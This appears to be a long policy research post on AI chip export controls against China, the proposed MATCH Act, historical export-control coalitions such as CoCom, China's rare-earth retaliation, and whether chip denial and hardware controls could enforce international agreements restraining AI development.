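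But China began trying to replace foreign lithography long before it had to. The state-backed toolmaker SMEE dates from 2002 and the "Made in China 2025" industrial plan from 2015. The Netherlands first blocked an EUV sale in 2019, and the broad American controls followed in 2022. More recently, the Chinese government has limited its own companies' use of H200s that Washington was willing to sell. Freer trade seems unlikely to have persuaded China to stop.

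The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic machines but less able to get what they need to improve those machines. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* helps to compare the two effects by estimating how many times more computing power the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese firms can use, including chips they rent abroad.

| US policy | Chinese chipmaking expands slowly | Chinese chipmaking expands quickly |
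|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls, well enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

ASML's argument implies that tighter controls move China from the left column to the right. Even if they did so completely, the American lead in 2030 would still be about fivefold, the same as with looser controls and slow Chinese expansion. On these figures, tighter controls would reduce the American lead before 2030 only slightly if ASML is right, and would increase it greatly if ASML is wrong.

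The argument is stronger after 2030, because China would then have a more capable industry and fewer reasons to fear being refused chips. A government that expects to need its power to withhold chips soon should worry less about China making its own than a government that wants to keep that power for twenty years.

### When might the leverage weaken?

One of the more careful forecasts, by AI Futures Project, uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use. One method adds the time the world industry needed to the date when China began. Serious commercial work on EUV started in 1997 and led to volume production of 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 23 years later. If China started in 2015, it would get there in 2038. The other method matches China's latest machine to an old one from ASML and assumes that China will take as long as ASML did to progress from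 there.

| Method | Immersion DUV good enough for 7-nanometre chips | EUV good enough for 5-nanometre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time since work began | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Closest ASML machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

These dates depend on one company's experience and on which machine is chosen as the match. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reports an analyst's view that China is a little further behind than AI Futures Project thinks. Starting the second method from 2004 would delay the projected EUV date to about 2041.

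China could also go faster than ASML did. It knows which approaches worked, such as using tin droplets to make the light, and can avoid some of ASML's dead ends. It can take apart ASML machines and hire former ASML employees, and its hackers have repeatedly broken into the company. AI tools can already help with the software in a lithography machine and may soon speed up simulations and experiments. How much time they will save is perhaps the biggest uncertainty, since engineers still have to test materials and run wafers. But Chinese suppliers have less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf, and Chinese chipmakers can teach a toolmaker less than TSMC could teach ASML.

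Other forecasts range from the late 2020s to beyond the mid-2030s. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, expects domestic lithography equipment to become steadily more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Participants on the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 80 percent chance of yes to *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023). The specialists Jo interviewed doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. These views conflict less than they seem, because a company can offer a machine for sale long before chipmakers can rely on it.

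The leverage will probably weaken one chokepoint at a time. Chinese memory production should ease Huawei's worst shortage around 2028 to 2030, though its chips will still be weaker. From the early or middle 2030s, domestic immersion machines could let China make far more chips at roughly the standard it achieves today. The EUV chokepoint looks likely to last until the late 2030s, with perhaps a one-in-five chance that it ends before 2033.

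Even if China built its own EUV machine, it might still depend on foreign suppliers. Chinese firms have barely begun research on the light-sensitive coatings that EUV needs. If their factories still had to import these from Japan, the Japanese government could stop production by blocking exports.

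## Will the supplier countries hold together, and can China retaliate?

Japan could cut off those coatings almost alone, because its companies make nearly all of them. Cutting off some other supplies would require several governments to agree. ASML and Nikon both make immersion DUV machines, so China can buy them unless the Netherlands and Japan both refuse. For high-bandwidth memory, South Korea and the United States would both have to refuse. EUV machines are easier to withhold, because any one of the Netherlands, Germany and the United States could probably stop a sale.

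When several governments all have to refuse, the chance that at least one gives in grows over time. Suppose each of three governments has a 90 percent chance of keeping up its refusal in any given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all three are still refusing after five years is 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 21 percent, compared with 59 percent for one government. Real governments influence each other, and Washington puts a lot of pressure on its allies. The proposed MATCH Act would show how much pressure those allies will accept.

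### What the MATCH Act would ban

The name stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. American toolmakers already face stricter limits on their sales to China than Dutch and Japanese ones do, and the bill would make the allies catch up. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), the text as introduced, would work like this:

1. American agencies list the chipmaking machines that China and a few other countries cannot yet make in quantity at a comparable standard. The list must include every immersion DUV machine.
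2. American diplomats ask allied governments to stop selling these machines to China and to stop servicing equipment in its advanced factories. Servicing includes repairs, training and software updates, even from a distance.
3. After 150 days, the agencies either certify to Congress that all the allies have complied or name those that have not.
4. The United States then applies its own ban to machines from the countries it has named. It can claim jurisdiction over the whole machine or restrict the American parts inside it.

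ASML would find the last step hard to evade because its light sources come from San Diego. It would need American permission to ship a machine even after the Dutch government had approved the shipment. Factories that foreign companies already run in China would be exempt from the ban.

Later versions are less strict. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) extended the deadline in April. The bill's sponsor offered the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) for the annual defence bill in June, and it kept the extension.

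| | As introduced | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Sales of listed machines to China | Refused | Refused unless there is a strong reason to approve |
| Servicing | Refused | Needs a licence |
| Law expires after | 5 years | 5 years |

News reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days, so it is unclear which terms a final law would contain. The difference matters for servicing because a government that requires a licence can still allow the work by granting one.

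### The American case for the bill

In *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026), Kim, a Democrat, argues that controlling advanced chips is not enough if China can buy the means to make its own. His Republican co-sponsor, Pete Ricketts, says that Beijing uses front companies to get around the present rules, which target named companies. A ban on sales to all of China would remove the need to work out which Chinese buyer is behind an order.

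Ricketts also complains that the current arrangement "puts American companies last", because foreign competitors can take business that American law requires American companies to refuse. European arms makers had the same worry about American competitors after the United States stayed out of the 1919 Saint-Germain convention. The complaint is reasonable, and it also affects whether the controls work, because China loses little if a Dutch or Japanese company replaces the American one.

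Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the bill, points out that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years.

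Part of the case for a deadline is that Chinese factories used the last delay to stock up. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, but the Dutch licensing rules for advanced immersion machines only took effect in September 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

Stockpiling also explains why the bill's supporters care so much about servicing. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would do little to those two firms before about 2029. But according to the same article, the share of working chips from Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) expects the bill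 to hold back Chinese AI "from 2027 onward", and that date looks plausible only if the servicing ban survives.

### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch government has objected at every stage. In June its ministers went to Washington to discuss the bill for the second time in a short period, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left the talks mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the foreign ministry said that the Netherlands must continue to make its own decisions about Dutch exports. It prefers to judge each sale separately.

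The dispute intensified as a vote approached. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) described the government's 26 November warning as one of its strongest yet and reported that parliament supported ASML. In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress. Sjoerdsma then arranged talks for 9 and 10 December, which The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) called a last-minute effort.

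The European Union has taken the same side. Maroš Šefčovič, its trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on each other, IO+ reported. But the EU cannot license or block an ASML sale itself, so its support is mainly diplomatic.

Money is an obvious reason for the opposition. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. Based on its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the company would lose almost €5 billion in revenue a year. A ban could also force ASML to break either American or Chinese law, because Beijing can use its "blocking rules" to forbid companies to obey certain foreign sanctions.

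European governments' goals also differ from Washington's. Reiners (2026) argues in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that they have no interest in undermining Chinese AI and even benefit from a competitor to the leading American developers. They are becoming tougher on China, but mostly to protect European industry from Chinese competition. They can also object that Washington has been licensing Nvidia's H200 for sale to China while asking the Dutch to give up sales of older technology.

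None of this has weakened the refusal to sell EUV machines. The Netherlands has blocked those sales since 2019, through several changes of government in both countries. The coalition seems fairly reliable on a narrow ban it has already accepted, but much less reliable each time the United States tries to widen the ban.

### Where the bill stood in early December

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In July the bill's supporters moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

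Congress passes a defence bill every year, but this one has been unusually contentious. The House approved its version by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Reiners writes that the MATCH Act still looked unlikely to become law until the scandal over chips smuggled through Megaspeed in November.

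Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 for changes, even after the lawmakers in charge had agreed to include it. He still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to chip technology, so the delay would probably bring ASML only temporary relief.

Even if the president signed the bill at the end of December, a 240-day deadline would not expire until late August 2027. The White House would then have some discretion over how strictly to apply the law. Reiners thinks President Trump might not enforce the toughest parts, because he wants good relations with Xi Jinping, but a later president could.

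### How CoCom worked and where it leaked

In 1949 the United States and its allies created CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members were the United States, most other NATO countries and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, uses CoCom's record to judge the current controls on China.

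CoCom was an informal "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty and no penalties of its own. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate lists of goods that members should not sell, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws. Decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could keep an item off the lists or, once it was listed, block another member's request for an exception. By the late 1970s the United States was requesting more exceptions than any other member.

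CoCom's rules for China were stricter than those for the Soviet Union, and their collapse shows how a coalition can fail without anyone cheating. Britain wanted more trade with China and thought it pointless to deny Beijing goods that the Soviet Union could buy and pass on. In 1957 it announced that it would stop applying the extra restrictions. Most other members soon followed, leaving the United States to maintain them largely alone.

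Companies also broke the rules in secret. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling equipment for making ship propellers. The handful of machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, where Stalin's navy had begun building *Sovetsky Soyuz*. American investigators traced the sale in 1987, after finding that Soviet submarines had become much quieter. NATO had lost an advantage in tracking them that it had spent years building.

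The MATCH Act has a close precedent, in which Washington tried to force its allies to follow its sanctions and they resisted successfully. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan extended American sanctions to European companies that were using American technology to make equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British government ordered its companies not to comply. One was John Brown, the old armour and battleship builder, which was making turbines at Clydebank under an American licence. The United States punished John Brown and several other firms, but it lifted the sanctions in November.

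CoCom probably still slowed the Soviet Union down. An American official who ran the Defense Department's export controls estimated in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to a lead of about two to five years over the Soviets. The CIA soon found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits for weapons. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy itself was probably a bigger obstacle, because Soviet industry could not make good use of much of the technology it obtained.

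### Why controls on China may be harder

Lind and Mastanduno expect the current controls to face the same problems under worse conditions. Chinese firms are much better than Soviet ones were at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it. China is also central to the world economy, so its suppliers have more to lose. And not all American allies in Europe and Asia see China as the kind of threat that the Soviet Union posed to them.

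They also warn that lists of banned goods grow. The Biden administration promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. CoCom started with a similar aim, but its list grew because almost any advanced industry can help an army and American politicians had reasons to appear tough. In the 1970s officials began to shift from restricting products to restricting the knowledge needed to make them, which brought far more civilian trade under the controls. Every addition gave allies another reason to object and officials more to check.

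The chip controls are much easier to monitor than CoCom's, which covered thousands of products from many manufacturers. Toshiba could sell a milling machine quietly, but ASML could hardly hide the sale of an EUV machine, because installing one takes a team of specialists. Lind and Mastanduno reply that governments with a chokepoint are tempted to use it for too many things, and that the target keeps adapting while the coalition tires. The MATCH Act dispute supports their first point. Their analogy is weaker for EUV machines, and I expect the EUV controls to outlast the others.

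### China's controls on minerals

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, lasers and many other products. It refines around 90 percent of the world's supply and makes about the same share of the strongest magnets. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is required for some specialised chips. The Chinese government controls these exports alone, so it does not have to hold a coalition together.

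It began to use this power in answer to American chip controls and then to tariffs:

| Date | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Requires export licences for gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after new American chip controls |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, for all countries |
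| October 2025 | Adds five rare earths and claims control over some goods made abroad |
| January 2026 | Bans exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces, during a quarrel over Taiwan |

The licence requirements of April 2025 had the quickest effect. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week, Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan, and several European parts makers shut down production lines. Reiners notes that European companies suffered in a dispute mainly between China and the United States.

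The United States retaliated by restricting chip-design software, among other things. In a deal made in London in June, China agreed to approve more magnet exports, and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July the United States also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker AI chip made for the Chinese market. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said this was part of the bargain over magnets. China had thus used its mineral exports to get the United States to loosen a control on AI chips.

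China's October 2025 rules went further and created a Chinese version of the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign manufacturer would have needed Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China would have given special scrutiny to applications connected with advanced chips, and the rules could have reached the makers of chipmaking machines.

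Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 percent. At the end of the month he met Xi in South Korea, and China suspended the October rules for a year. It also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In return, the United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods, to 10 percent, and suspended for a year a new rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. It kept its ban on Nvidia's best chips. The April licensing system also stayed in place, so China could still slow shipments.

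It is hard to say how much the minerals contributed to the US concessions, because both deals also covered tariffs and other trade. But the United States did make concessions on technology that it had previously treated as a matter of national security.

China also retaliated against the Netherlands that autumn. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's products. Carmakers on three continents began to run short of chips, and Honda halted a factory in Mexico. China relaxed the ban in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Having backed down over cheap car chips, the Dutch government would have good reason to worry about what China might do over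 ASML.

### Mutual dependence

The naval powers of 1935 could ignore each other's arms makers, and Britain never had to check its battleships for Japanese steel. The United States and China lack that independence, even in weapons. In 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters for about a month after learning that a magnet in the engine contained a Chinese alloy. It then granted a waiver because the part could not be replaced quickly in aircraft that were already built.

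If China cut off magnet exports, production lines abroad could stop within weeks, because factories use up magnets every day. China would feel the loss of new AI chips only gradually, so in a short dispute it can probably do more visible damage.

A long dispute should favour the chip suppliers. Rare-earth refining is dirty and unprofitable at Chinese prices, but other countries know how to do it. After China held back shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and cut China's share of Japanese supply from about 90 percent to roughly 60 percent over the following decade. In 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed an American mining company, MP Materials, a minimum price for ten years. The Admiralty did much the same for its armour makers in the 1920s. Some heavier rare earths will take longer to replace, but probably not as long as EUV machines.

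Until then, China can choose which coalition member to punish. The United States gets most of the benefit from denying China chips, while the Netherlands or Japan may lose both sales and access to Chinese materials. The MATCH Act calls on officials to assess incentives for allies but provides no money to compensate them. Compensating ASML for part of its losses or sharing a stockpile of magnets would probably do more to hold the coalition together than another deadline.

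Mutual dependence may also make a chip embargo less dangerous than the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. Japan had little to withhold that the United States needed. Its main export was silk, which Americans used for stockings, parachutes and powder bags for heavy guns, but they had stocks and were already switching to nylon. Japan's leaders could accept American terms, run out of oil or fight. China can respond to an embargo with one of its own and then negotiate, as it did twice in 2025.

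## Could control over chips enforce an agreement to restrain AI?

Refusing to sell a country advanced chips gives it a reason to accept limits on AI only if accepting them would end the refusal. That depends on the suppliers' motive, and the refusal looks the same from outside whatever the motive is. If the suppliers want the country to join an agreement, it can sign and accept inspections. If they are punishing it for a breach, it can stop the forbidden work and let inspectors confirm this. If they simply want to keep it behind, it can do nothing to get the chips.

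### Keeping a rival behind

American controls on China have so far served mainly to slow it down. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) want the controls to keep serving that purpose. They see AI as an industrial competition over chips, factories, energy and talent, and want the United States and its allies to deny all of these to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as far as they can. They offer China nothing in return because they do not want an agreement.

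*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also proposes denying chips, but mainly to terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the United States and China to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one seemed close to building an AI system that could dominate or endanger everyone else, the other could spy on the project, tamper with its training, attack its cooling or power supply, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Denying chips to reckless groups helps because they might ignore such threats.

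Hendrycks and colleagues propose strengthening denial through licensing and through controls built into the chips. Every seller of advanced chips would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and officials would check that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be, with help from tamper-evident cameras. A chip can also estimate its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, and it could shut down if it had left the permitted country. It could also require regular cryptographic permission to keep working, so a smuggled chip would eventually stop. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not to end it.

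*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium on AI development, partly because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and partly because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. But the paper's own scheme has a similar problem, since a government has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to sabotage the project. The paper recommends inspections for this reason. Its objection is therefore strongest against a treaty without verification.

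### Pressing a country to join

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would turn the existing export controls into a condition of membership. The agreement borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept international safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety and security standards. Countries that met them could import the best AI chips in large numbers, and others could reapply once they had improved.

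Belfield would build the system in stages:

1. Every advanced AI chip gets a unique identity, and sellers record each transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it.
2. Suppliers document who has held each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips carry security features, such as location checks or limits on how many can work together.
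4. Members stop selling large quantities of these chips to countries outside the agency.

The agreement would leave almost all trade in chips unrestricted. Belfield cites an estimate that the best AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a country outside the agreement could still buy phones, cars and ordinary computers. The agreement would also need only a few suppliers to cooperate. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 makers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers.

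This kind of pressure would probably work best on countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want many chips and have no leading chip industry. They might resent an arrangement that divided the world into countries with and without full access, as many governments resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China would be a much harder case. Belfield expects the agency's first members to be American allies, but argues that the agreement would at least give China a way to get the present controls loosened. China would be better off only if it believed that a body led by its rival would ever certify it.

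The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives China a better reason to join, because China would help run the system. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus. Normally, only members could buy AI chips from other members. They could also keep running existing AI services under supervision. Chipmaking machines are controlled more strictly, with each transfer needing the council's consent. This is meant to guard against a country joining, building a chip industry and then leaving, since its factories could keep making new chips after the ones it already had were out of date.

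If China and the United States both joined an agreement, the threat of being denied chips would apply to everyone else. The drafters estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause might last a couple of years before someone else did. They think the two countries together could persuade or pressure nearly all the others to take part.

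### Punishing a breach

Refusing to sell new chips to a country that breaks the agreement would punish it slowly. Training a leading model takes months, and the refusal would not stop a training run already under way on chips the country has. The country would suffer later, as other countries' chips improved and its own did not. That prospect might deter a government that wanted steady access to new chips, but probably not one that expected a single forbidden system to decide its rivalry with the United States.

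Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose avoiding this delay by building the refusal into the hardware. Their "pause button" combines export controls, production quotas and a chip registry with chips that limit how much training they can do or need a licence to keep working. They compare it to income tax, most of which employers withhold before paying workers, while auditors look for the rest afterwards. Built-in limits would likewise prevent most forbidden training, and inspectors would look for evasion.

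A country that broke the agreement could then lose the use of chips it already owned, which would hurt much sooner than an ordinary embargo. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready. A political problem also remains, because whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's data centres during an unrelated quarrel. Neither China nor the United States is likely to give that power to the other's companies or agencies.

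The draft treaty relies more on inspectors. If one member suspected another, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The suspected country acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the council can order an inspection, and the country must open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
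4. As a last resort, members may sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its facilities.

This procedure could work against a small country. It looks much weaker against the United States or China, because the council can order an inspection only if both agree, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The last step does not require the council's approval, so in a serious dispute between the two countries, the treaty would end up close to the mutual threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

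### Who would restrain the United States?

Denying chips does not restrain members of the coalition that supplies them, because the United States would not embargo itself if it broke an agreement. The four proposals deal with this problem in different ways.

| Proposal | Who could lose access to chips? | What would restrain American developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Countries without certified AI regulation | American regulation |
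| Pause button | Anyone who trains above the agreed limit | Limits built into their own chips |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Terrorist groups and small pariah states | Fear of sabotage |
| Draft treaty | Countries outside it, and members that break it | Inspections, Chinese vetoes and fear of sabotage |

In principle, foreign suppliers could also restrain the United States. If Taiwan stopped supplying processors or South Korea stopped supplying memory, American firms would run short of new AI chips within months. A Japanese ban on exports of light-sensitive coatings could take effect almost as quickly, though it would also stop factories in Taiwan and South Korea. A Dutch refusal to supply or service EUV machines would take longer to have an effect, since chipmakers already own many of them and could run them for some time without ASML's help.

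In practice, these governments are very unlikely to try. Taiwan depends on American weapons and hopes for American protection against China. Japan and South Korea host American troops. TSMC, Samsung and ASML all need American machines, software or parts, so Washington could retaliate within weeks. American companies are also among the three firms' best customers. The United States already has far more chips than any other country and could keep using them.

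The suppliers could be more useful if the United States had already accepted an agreement. They could then require every large customer, including American ones, to register its chips and admit inspectors. That would be easier to defend in Washington than an embargo, because the suppliers would be applying rules the United States had agreed to. The draft treaty allows the council to admit other countries with "specific leverage over AI development", which could describe the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

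Taiwan's legal status makes it a special case. It does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The drafters suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

The treaty would also let China limit American chipmaking, a power it lacks today. Since the council has to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment, China could block the sale of an ASML machine to a factory in Arizona. This provision does more than any other in the draft to even out the two sides' leverage. It is also one of the hardest to imagine the Senate accepting, and the drafters acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI.

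### What the 2026 pacing proposals would bind

The US government can restrain American developers without foreign help. It can fine them, inspect them or forbid a training run. It could also, as Belfield suggests, deny large stocks of chips to companies that don't accept oversight.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, has asked the American government to use some of these powers. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out a plan for legislation in November. Leading developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators access much like an employee's. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger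 model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this wait as a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

Such a law would bind companies within reach of American courts, but not Chinese developers. If an American company had a six-month lead over its nearest Chinese competitor, one 90-day wait would use up half of it. Export controls could help by lengthening the lead, so that the wait used up a smaller share of it. A government could therefore keep China behind to give its own developers time to be careful. But the controls would not oblige developers to use the time that way, and without a law like Amodei's, American companies could just as easily use it to get further ahead.

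Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a looser proposal on 30 November. They want developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. This would bind only the companies that signed it. Chinese companies could sign too, but no supplier would have to cut off a signatory that cheated, including OpenAI.

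Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may be sincere about the danger and still benefit from rules that keep its competitors from catching up. That is a good reason to prefer a law with outside evaluators to a promise among companies, though such a law may be hard to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

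An American law would give China better evidence of restraint than a voluntary agreement would, but Congress could repeal it at any time. If China had limited its own developers in return, it could not respond to a repeal by threatening a chip embargo. It would have to rely on its minerals, on building faster itself or on sabotage.

### How fast does a lead grow?

A simple formula shows what a cut-off can do to two countries' relative computing power:

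R = s × ((1 + h) ÷ (1 + g))<sup>t</sup>

If the target starts with a share s of the suppliers' compute, and its compute grows at a yearly rate of h while theirs grows at g, its share after t years is R = s × ((1 + h) ÷ (1 + g))<sup>t</sup>. Suppose the target starts with a fifth as much compute as the suppliers. After the cut-off, it adds 20 percent a year from its own factories, while the suppliers double their compute each year. After two years, its share is 0.2 × (1.2 ÷ 2)<sup>2</sup> = 0.072, or about one fourteenth.

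The result is very different if the suppliers also stop expanding, as they might under an agreement to restrain AI.

| Years after the cut-off | Suppliers' lead if they double each year | Suppliers' lead if they stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 4.2 times |
| 2 | 14 times | 3.5 times |
| 3 | 23 times | 2.9 times |
| 5 | 64 times | 2 times |

These growth rates are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. In the middle column, the suppliers' lead grows mostly because they expand their own compute. The target's compute increases in both cases, reaching about two and a half times its starting level after five years. If the suppliers restrain themselves while the target does not, their lead shrinks even with the embargo in force. A coalition that wanted to stop expanding its compute would therefore need to deny the target nearly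 everything, including the means to make its own chips, or persuade it to stop too.

### How fast does a ceiling wear away?

The formula counts only compute, and developers learn to do more with the same amount. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the compute a country needs fell at the same rate, a country with one-fourteenth of the leader's compute could match what the leader could do at the start in just over a year (log 14 ÷ log 13).

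That figure is only a rough guide to training, because it measures what customers pay to use a model. Prices can fall because chips improve, suppliers compete or a developer has used a large model to teach a smaller one. But a country under embargo cannot buy the better chips, and somebody has to train the large model first. Developers can also tune a model to do well on a particular test.

The draft treaty uses a more relevant estimate, that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls by a factor of three each year. Lamberth and Scharre's figures for image recognition give a slightly slower rate.

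| What is falling | Yearly fall | Time to make up a fourteenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given benchmark score | 13-fold | 1 year |
| Computation to train a model to a given standard | 3-fold | 2.4 years |
| Computation to reach a given ImageNet score | 2.5-fold | 2.9 years |

Even at the slower rates, an embargo would not keep a country below a fixed level of ability for long. It could still keep the country behind, because the leader can usually adopt the same improvements and apply them to more chips, so it should have a better system by the time the follower matches its old one.

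An agreement can lower its ceiling on training runs as methods improve, but not forever. The draft treaty would set the ceiling at 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. If the computation needed fell threefold a year, after five years a run of about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations would achieve as much as one of 10<sup>24</sup> at the start. The treaty would not monitor a run that small, and sixteen Nvidia H100 chips could finish it in about three days.

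The drafters would try to slow this progress by restricting research into more efficient training, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden advances as well as gradual ones. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have experts regularly revise the limit, using tests of what models can do. Both approaches depend on people and inspections, which an embargo on chips does not replace.

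### What about the chips already installed?

A country that has stockpiled chips can exceed a low ceiling without buying any more. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites, would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Larger groups would take proportionally less time if they worked equally efficiently.

| H100-equivalents in one place | Could outsiders find them? | Time to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
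|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months |

The Horinger data centre, with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, could in theory do the work in an afternoon. Even if Huawei's chips and software made it ten times slower, the work would take only a day and a half.

To find the chips, the treaty would give members 120 days to register every group larger than sixteen H100-equivalents and move it to a site that inspectors could visit. Members would update the register every 90 days and could not move or destroy chips without supervision. Governments could check sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and protect whistleblowers. This would probably find the big data centres, but a few thousand hidden chips could still exceed the ceiling within days.

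Hendrycks and colleagues think that a firmware update could add location checks and licences to some chips already in use. The treaty's drafters reply that an owner could refuse the update. That seems true of an owner who wants to cheat, but the update could help with honest owners whose chips might later be stolen or resold.

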